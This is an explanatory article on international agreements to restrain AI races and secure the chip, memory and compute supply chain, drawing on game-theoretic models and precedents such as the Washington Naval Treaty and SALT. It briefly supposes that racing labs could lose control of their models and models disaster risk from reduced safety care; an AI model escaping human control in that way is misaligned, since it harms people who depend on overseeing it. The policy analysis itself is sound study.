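# International agreements to restrain an AI arms race and secure the AI supply chain: proposals and precedents

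## What is being raced for, and what does the AI supply chain consist of?

International agreements on the AI race are deals between states that would slow or limit competition in artificial intelligence, or would protect the chips, data and models on which AI depends. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system a country or company may build, but states have long made agreements to cap missile numbers, ban whole classes of weapon, open nuclear plants to inspectors and withhold certain goods from enemies. Since the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, governments, scholars and AI companies have argued over how much of that experience applies to AI.

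### Three races under one name

An AI arms race, in the broad sense, is a situation in which states or firms speed up their AI work mainly because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The phrase is used for three different contests. Armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command. AI laboratories, and the governments behind them, compete to build the most capable general-purpose model. Some expect this contest to end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or in superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Companies compete for customers, and countries for the revenue that follows. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan combines all three contests. As *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out, the plan promises global standards, economic gains and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem".

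An agreement would have to limit different things in each race. In the military race, it would limit a type of weapon or a use, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automation shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. In the race for general models, an agreement would limit training, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may cut corners on safety until people lose control of the models. The case for a treaty is weakest in the market race. Arbel and Tokson think a commercial lead in AI differs little from a lead in any other global industry, since customers switch models easily.

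Whether "arms race" fits any of these is disputed. The term became prominent with the naval rivalry of the late nineteenth century, and CEPA's *AI and arms races* describes its use today as mostly political rhetoric, a way to press for more spending. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works, in which scholars tend to reject the term for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with widespread civilian uses, but to accept that an arms race in military AI could form part of the wider competition. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst writing for CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, doubted that the term fits even military AI. He has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real competition is over which armed force adopts it best. The budget figure is a fair point against a spending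 race, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because a force can hurry software into service out of fear without spending much.

For general models, the doubt is whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, did not think a race to AGI was under way, and a year later, with Rendall, they still judged that China did not appear bent on one. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. American officials have still talked as if the race with China were real. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such talk can start a race through the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own defence, another sees this as a threat and arms in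 turn, and both end up less safe.

Arbel and Tokson add that a race needs a finish line, and that a lead in AI does not last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods; four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. They concede that a lead could last if AI improved itself and so compounded the advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit this effect. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible in the current use of AI coding agents to build AI.

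*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the arms-race frame weakens domestic regulation and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. Other authors accept the frame. Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) expects AI to reorder the sources of military power, and Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) concludes that the United States should go as fast as it can.

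Arbel and Tokson themselves cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as counterexamples to leakage. In both fields the leader has stayed ahead for decades because its advantage rests on factories, capital and craft knowledge that nobody can copy from a published paper, which is why so much policy targets hardware.

### From ore to model

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform. The AI supply chain has several, and neither the United States nor China controls all of them.

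**Minerals.** AI processors are made of silicon, but the electronics around them need small amounts of rarer elements. Gallium goes into chips for communications, defence equipment and high-performance computers. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). The United States produced none and imported about $15 million worth, so a chokepoint can involve little money. China banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2026 that gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China. China has a similar hold on the rare earths used in permanent magnets, with about 60% of mining, over 90% of refining and almost 95% of magnet-making, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are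 needed to address supply chain risks*.

**Chip-making machines.** Factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands makes every EUV machine in the world. It shipped 48 in 2025 and holds about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with it only in the older deep ultraviolet machines. China still buys those from ASML, and a third of the systems the company sold in 2025 went there, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The older machines can make fairly advanced chips with repeated exposures, but more slowly and at higher cost. The tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer come mainly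 from American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

**Design.** Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design the large majority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI trends, estimated in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips this year and Huawei 1.5 million. Huawei's best chip runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Design is not a strict chokepoint, since Huawei has capable designers and its difficulties are in the next three steps of the supply chain.

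**Fabrication.** Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips, and transistor density is a more telling comparison for AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

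**High-bandwidth memory.** AI chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives, so manufacturers stack memory in layers and place it right beside the processor. Three firms supplied essentially all of this memory in the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix of South Korea with 50%, Samsung with 33% and Micron of the United States with 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Epoch AI identifies this memory as the tightest limit on Huawei's output, which could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made supplies. However, the Chinese memory maker CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory in a year.

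**Packaging.** The processor and memory then have to be joined on a single base with thousands of fine connections. TSMC also leads in packaging, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that the company had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. SemiMedia reported that ASE and SPIL, also Taiwanese, take the orders TSMC cannot fill. A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore stop both fabrication and packaging.

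**Data centres and power.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data but measures electrical power instead of chip speed, and puts China's share at about 11%. Any agreement that fixed national shares would first have to settle which measure to use. Many countries can generate power, so it is not a chokepoint; the United Arab Emirates alone has announced projects of 5 gigawatts.

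### How to count compute

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, ties these steps together. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

The third factor, the share of top speed that chips achieve, is below 100% because chips sit idle while data travels between them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. If a company runs 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40%, the total is 10⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival whose chips are half as fast can reach the same total with twice as many chips or twice as much time, though spreading the work over more chips usually lowers the share of speed achieved. Export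 controls limit the number and speed of chips, while a cap on the size of a training run would limit total computation.

Speed also depends on how many bits each number has. US export rules therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Huawei's 2026 output of 1.5 million chips equals 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. The world's stock was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds that, so a limit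 on new chips would soon matter more than a count of existing ones.

### Data, weights and access

The parts of the supply chain beyond the data centre, data and model weights, are not physical and have no chokepoints. Text for training is plentiful. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words. Training uses data and compute to produce model weights, the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models released by the United States in 2025, 30 by China and 5 by South Korea. Many developers, especially Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall a file once others have copied it.

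Remote access gets around the physical controls in two ways. A company can rent chips in another country's data centres without moving any across a border. Renting is normal practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic obtain almost all their compute from cloud providers. A company can also query a rival's model extensively and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

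### Kinds of instrument

The five main ways for states to agree on these issues differ mostly in who must take part and who enforces the agreement.

| Instrument | What the parties do | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Accept duties that bind them in international law | The parties, sometimes with an inspectorate | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Political declaration | Make a public promise without legal force | Nobody; a breach costs reputation | US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, 2023 |
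| Export-control group | Agree on a list of goods to license or refuse | Each member, under its own law | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Investment partnership | Coordinate money and purchases to build trusted sources of supply | Contracts and common interest | Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the chip supply chain |
| Communication channel | Exchange messages or warnings in a crisis | Nobody; it works while both sides answer | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |

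An arms-control treaty or a hotline works only if the rival joins, whereas an export-control group or an investment partnership usually exists to keep a rival out.

### Restraint and protection

Agreements about AI serve two aims, restraint between rivals and protection among partners, and work on one can undo the other. Chips are the clearest example, because a state that cannot buy them has a strong reason to make them. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports projections by the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about half. However, the controls have also kept that market small, and Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia. The controls did not create China's ambition to make chips, since it adopted its Made in China 2025 industrial plan years earlier, but they probably made the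 effort more urgent and guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers.

Denying a rival the inputs to AI also makes it harder to negotiate with. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, infer that any plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. China could make the same objection to a cap on AI training introduced while Americans owned most of the chips. Dodge and Hochberg argue, conversely, that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it would cheat while the United States obeyed. They conclude that Washington should refuse to negotiate and deny China as many inputs as it can. Their case depends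 heavily on the claim that nobody could verify an agreement. Verification could also weaken security, because inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn things that its owner wants to keep secret.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz also describes, would use the chokepoints to serve both aims. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed outside. Access to chips would then give countries a reason to accept limits. Critics say a club of rich suppliers would deepen the inequality that many states already resent in the nuclear order. The offer would also appeal to China only while China needs foreign chips and memory, though Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap this decade.

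## When do rivals agree to limit a race, and when do they keep the bargain?

Offering chips in return for restraint would be an arms-control bargain, and such bargains are rare. States spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output, on their armed forces in 2016, mostly without any agreed limit on what they bought. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this as puzzling as war, because arming, like fighting, is an expensive way to reach a settlement that the two sides could have negotiated without the expense.

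### Fear and temptation

The security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm another, helps explain when rivals limit a race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses two games to distinguish cheating out of fear from cheating out of temptation. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter would rather trap a stag with the others than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who suspects that a neighbour will chase a rabbit has reason to do so first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so even a player who trusts the other has a reason to cheat. Both will cheat if they play only once, but restraint becomes possible in repeated play because each can respond to the other's cheating in later rounds.

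Leaders can also overlook the possibility of a bargain. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival British and Russian railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) and recommended building, without mentioning that neither side might build.

Jervis argues that rivals are more likely to show restraint when both gain more from it, when a race would harm them more, when a side that cheats gains less, and when the victim of cheating loses less. He gives most weight to the victim's loss. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected a catastrophe in that case.

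How much a victim of cheating loses depends partly on the weapons. Where defence is easier than attack, a state that falls behind can still protect itself, and where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, it can do so without alarming its neighbours. Europe before 1914 came close to the worst combination, in which attack seems easier and looks the same as defence. Its leaders were wrong about the advantage of attack, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender so heavily that each army would have been safer in its own lines. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle every contest will behave as though attack has the advantage, whether or not it does.

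### A worked example

Suppose two states agree to hold back. Each gets a payoff of R = 3 in every month that both hold back and P = 1 in every month that both race. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the cheater gets T = 5 and the victim gets 0. The victim discovers the cheating after k months, and from then on both race for good. Each state values next month's payoff at d times this month's, where the discount factor d is below 1. A government's d is lower if it is impatient or expects the agreement to collapse anyway.

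Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T for k months and P afterwards:

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + P dᵏ/(1 − d)

Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d = 0.9, the condition holds at six months (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not at seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48), so the victim must discover the cheating within six months. Restraint is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six months and 30.9 if it lasts seven.

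The deadline depends heavily on the assumptions. More patient governments, with d = 0.95, could tolerate 13 months of undetected cheating, and less patient ones, with d = 0.8, only three. If the payoff from secret racing were 9 instead of 5, the deadline would fall from six months to two. If the payoff from mutual restraint were 4 instead of 3, it would rise to 13 months, which is one reason for treaties to include rewards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that both the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology.

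The victim's payoff of 0 does not appear in the formula, but it affects whether a wary state signs. If detection takes six months, an agreement with an honest partner is worth 20 more than racing from the start, and an agreement with a cheat is worth 4.7 less. A state should therefore sign unless it puts the chance of being cheated above 81%. If being cheated brought a loss of 20 a month instead of a payoff of 0, the threshold would drop to 17%, which illustrates Jervis's point about the victim's loss.

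The example also assumes that punishment immediately follows discovery. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, contends that the United States is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations and keeps to agreements long after the opponent has stopped. So k should count the months until the victim responds. If officials notice a breach after three months and argue about it for a year, k is 15 and the cheat gains by cheating. Their reluctance makes some sense, because the victim also loses 2 a month in a permanent race. Both governments would do better to restore the agreement after a breach, and a government that expects this has less reason not to cheat.

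### When a short lead is decisive

The threat of a later race deters nobody who expects to have won by then. Let q be the chance that, by the time the victim responds, the cheat has a lead that nobody can reverse and goes on collecting 5 a month. The condition becomes:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)]

With d = 0.9, the bargain survives only if q is no higher than the figure in the right-hand column.

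| Months until the victim responds | Highest tolerable chance that the lead is decisive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 | None |

Those who most want to stop a race to superintelligence face a problem. The more decisive they expect an early lead to be, the more valuable a treaty would be, but the faster its parties would have to detect cheating.

Coe and Vaynman show that a decisive lead does not always rule out a deal. In their model, even a state that could arm quickly against a slow rival can strike a bargain, provided that monitoring is good enough and reveals nothing else of military use. Without a deal, the fast state arms anyway and its rival responds slowly. With one, if the fast state arms, the rival sees it at once and responds just as slowly, so the rival has lost nothing by agreeing, and both have saved money in the meantime. The rival still has to offer the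 fast state enough to make keeping the deal worthwhile. In the worked example, a state sure of winning an open race would not settle for 3 a month.

### Less care in a closer race

A race can also make the technology itself more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its care. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe success no better than a disaster. Suppose that skill can lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and that none of the n teams knows its own skill or anyone else's. Each team then chooses:

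care = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) each choose a care level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With four such teams, the chance of disaster rises to three-quarters. If there are two teams and their enmity is halved (e = 0.5), both take full care.

In this model, the risk rises when teams can see each other's skill. The leader's care then equals its lead divided by e, so two evenly matched enemies take almost none. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz reviews, also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. They add that spending on safety can increase the risk, because it can encourage developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. These models are deliberately simple, and real laboratories also lose customers and reputation when their products fail. Still, they suggest a problem for arms control.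 Openness helps rivals enforce a limit, but when there is no limit, it may let the team that is behind see that it could win by gambling.

### What inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman do not think that fear of secret cheating can by itself explain the shortage of agreements, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. The difficulty is what else the inspectors learn. The political scientists distinguish closed deals, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites, from open deals, in which the parties admit inspectors or hand over information. In slightly simplified notation, a closed deal is possible when:

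d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − c

λ is the chance that a period of secret arming produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt, and S is the value the two sides save by avoiding a race. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, and c is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the cheat expects to forfeit, and the right side is the cheat's expected profit.

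Inspectors raise τ, which makes the condition easier to meet, but they may also collect information that would help their own government in an arms race or a war. Beyond a certain degree of openness, that government would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections must allow enough access to expose cheating without reaching that point, and sometimes no level of access does both.

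Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly inspections can go when they threaten the host government's security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, Washington was encouraging his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the obstruction took place at sites tied to Saddam's security, and on captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. The recordings are unusually good evidence of motive, but Iraq is an extreme case, since few inspectors come from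 a government that is trying to topple their host.

Milder versions of this trade-off between inspection and security occurred among states that were not enemies. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its army and air force partly because it would have revealed stocks so low that France might have stopped trusting British guarantees. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could track without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in Cold War talks. The three groups of cases they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

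Several things could ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. If both sides trusted an outside body, it could do the inspecting and report only whether a state complies. Better satellites and sensors could make inspectors unnecessary, and open societies should be easier to watch. Negotiators can also narrow the inspections. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a factory-gate sensor that recognised banned missiles without revealing technical details of the others.

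### Telling military from civilian use

How severe this problem is depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military versions from its civilian ones, based on their physical form, how they are developed, where they are deployed and how quickly they could be converted. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If both use it widely, an inspector who checks one item also sees many things that the agreement does not cover.

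The table sorts 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970; early space technology. Best prospects for a limit | Warships, tanks, aircraft and most other conventional arms. Limits possible if states rely on spying or restrict inspections |
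| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology; early biotechnology. Limits possible with close inspection or a narrow ban | Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. Almost no working limits |

Space technology went from the best position for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit. By the 1970s spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and could use the same manoeuvre to wreck it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle such doubts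 but would reveal too much. The collapse of détente could instead explain the failures, although the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

AI software, like drones and cyber weapons, has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and both armies and businesses are using AI for many tasks. Large data centres are easier to find than software, but their chips look the same whatever they are computing.

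### What governments want from a deal

Even a limit that the parties could check needs both governments to want it. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) notes that discussion of arms control concentrates on proving compliance, and turns to research on why adversaries negotiate at all. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) divides the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020) adds in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

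Rivals can each seek an advantage and still reach a deal, since they may value different things, but the deal will fail if one side's advantage is too obvious. In another study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

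### Do treaties change what states do?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on treaties in every field of policy and found that only those on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. The world has more than 250,000 treaties. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect in numbers, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of these had enough detail for their results to be combined, and they covered 53 treaties, one of the team told Nautilus.

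The trade result fits the repeated game. A country that raises a forbidden tariff does so in public, and its partners can retaliate quickly. A government that breaks a human rights treaty mostly harms its own citizens, and other governments lose little by ignoring the breach. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman also tell policymakers that enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed likely to make treaties in other fields, including security, more effective. However, an average over 53 treaties on very different subjects is weak evidence about a closely monitored limit between two armed rivals.

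Comparisons of treaty members with non-members must account for selection, because states tend to sign treaties that require what they already meant to do. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all 80 sign a treaty against them. The other 20 are interested, and four of them sign. Half of those four, and half of the 16 that did not sign, then start a weapons programme. Two of the 84 members (2%) therefore seek the bomb, compared with eight of the 16 non-members (50%), even though the treaty changed no state's behaviour.

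In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) adjusted statistically for the factors that lead states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found members less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison of members and non-members, though no adjustment can fully capture a government's private intentions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all built nuclear weapons, while Iraq was a member when it came close to building one before the 1991 Gulf War.

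Coe and Vaynman argue that states mostly sign deals that are easy to check. If they are right, a good record for existing treaties would not show that a treaty on something harder to check would do as well.

### Four tests for a proposed limit

The theory suggests four questions to ask of any agreement, past or proposed.

1. Can the parties count what they are limiting? Battleships and missile silos are large, few and slow to build. For AI, the parties would have to agree whether to count chips or FLOP.

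2. Would they see cheating in time to respond? The deadline depends on how quickly a secret lead becomes useful, and it includes the time that governments take to decide. Past discoveries have often depended on luck. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Iraq's biological programme came to light after Saddam's son-in-law fled in a family quarrel.

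3. Would inspection expose too much? Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies guard their model weights and training methods at least as closely, and their governments regard some of these as national security secrets.

4. Does each party gain more from the agreement than from racing? The answer has to be yes for the side that is behind as well as the side that is ahead, and it has to stay yes when governments change or the technology improves.

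## Which arms limits held, and why?

States have agreed to limit battleships, missiles, warheads, poison gas, germs and ozone-destroying chemicals, and the four tests can be applied to that record. An agreement can hold in one sense and fail in another. Governments may comply fully with a cap but spend the savings on whatever it leaves out, or they may keep a ban for decades mainly because few of them wanted the weapon.

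### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships that their voters and treasuries did not want to pay for. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. The February 1922 treaty capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few named exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years.

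The treaty's text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), carefully defines a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water, in tons of 2,240 pounds. It also lists what a navy had to strip from a condemned ship within six months, from guns to range-finders, and gives 18 months for sinking the ship, breaking it up or turning it into a target. The treaty provides for no inspections. Each navy told the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how big the ship would be, and they otherwise relied on naval attachés, spies and newspapers.

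According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The total, including unfinished ships, was about 1.78 million tons, more than the 1.37 million they could keep under the three new caps.

Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage although its naval planners wanted 70%. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that Japan would lose an open race against a much larger economy, and that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Japan also won a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio that Japan would take. Congress,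 for its part, did not support President Wilson's plan to add more than 50 major ships. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to limit its weapons and does not create it. That fits the United States well but Japan less so, since Japan came down to 60% only after hard bargaining with negotiators who knew its limit.

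The race then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited warships other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not cap how many a navy could build. All the large navies soon built "treaty cruisers" of exactly that size, and talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. The gap stayed open for eight years, until the London treaty of 1930 capped total heavy-cruiser tonnage at 180,000 for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, and set separate caps on light cruisers, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

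The US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) point out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that the battleship quotas were nearly full in 1922 and the carrier quotas nearly empty, so navies finished half-built battlecruisers as carriers instead of scrapping them. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* began that way. The limits on battleships thus gave the big navies a reason to learn how to use carriers, which later replaced battleships as the dominant naval weapon. Krepon calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction because navies shifted to cruisers and submarines. That seems too harsh, since the battleship cap held and saved a great deal of money, but he is right that it did not end naval competition.

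Cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty was modest for a long time. British designers put reserve boiler water, which did not count toward a ship's tonnage, into the anti-torpedo compartments of two battleships. Italy's violations were larger. Its *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a wide margin, and in the mid-1930s it built battleships of over 40,000 tons and lied about their size. But the treaty ended because Japan withdrew. Japanese naval officers had resented their country's lower tonnage ratio from the start, and after the army seized Manchuria in 1931 the government wanted to be free of the limits. It gave the required two years' notice on 29 December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

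Some later critics blamed the naval treaties for leaving the United States unprepared in 1941. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London and ran the War Department during the Second World War, instead blamed Congress, the president and the public. The evidence favours Stimson's explanation, because under its 1936 building plans the United States would not have reached the tonnage the treaties allowed until 1942.

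### Launchers, but not warheads

The first nuclear limits between the superpowers had a similar gap. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 underground silos and up to 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. The United States accepted the lower figures because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

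Negotiators limited launchers because they could be counted from satellite photographs. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit inspectors, so each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The photographs showed silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on 550 of its land-based missiles and kept one on each of the other 504, so its 1,054 silos held 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union soon followed with missiles that carried up to ten. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments largely kept to its limits until late 1986, when the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded them.

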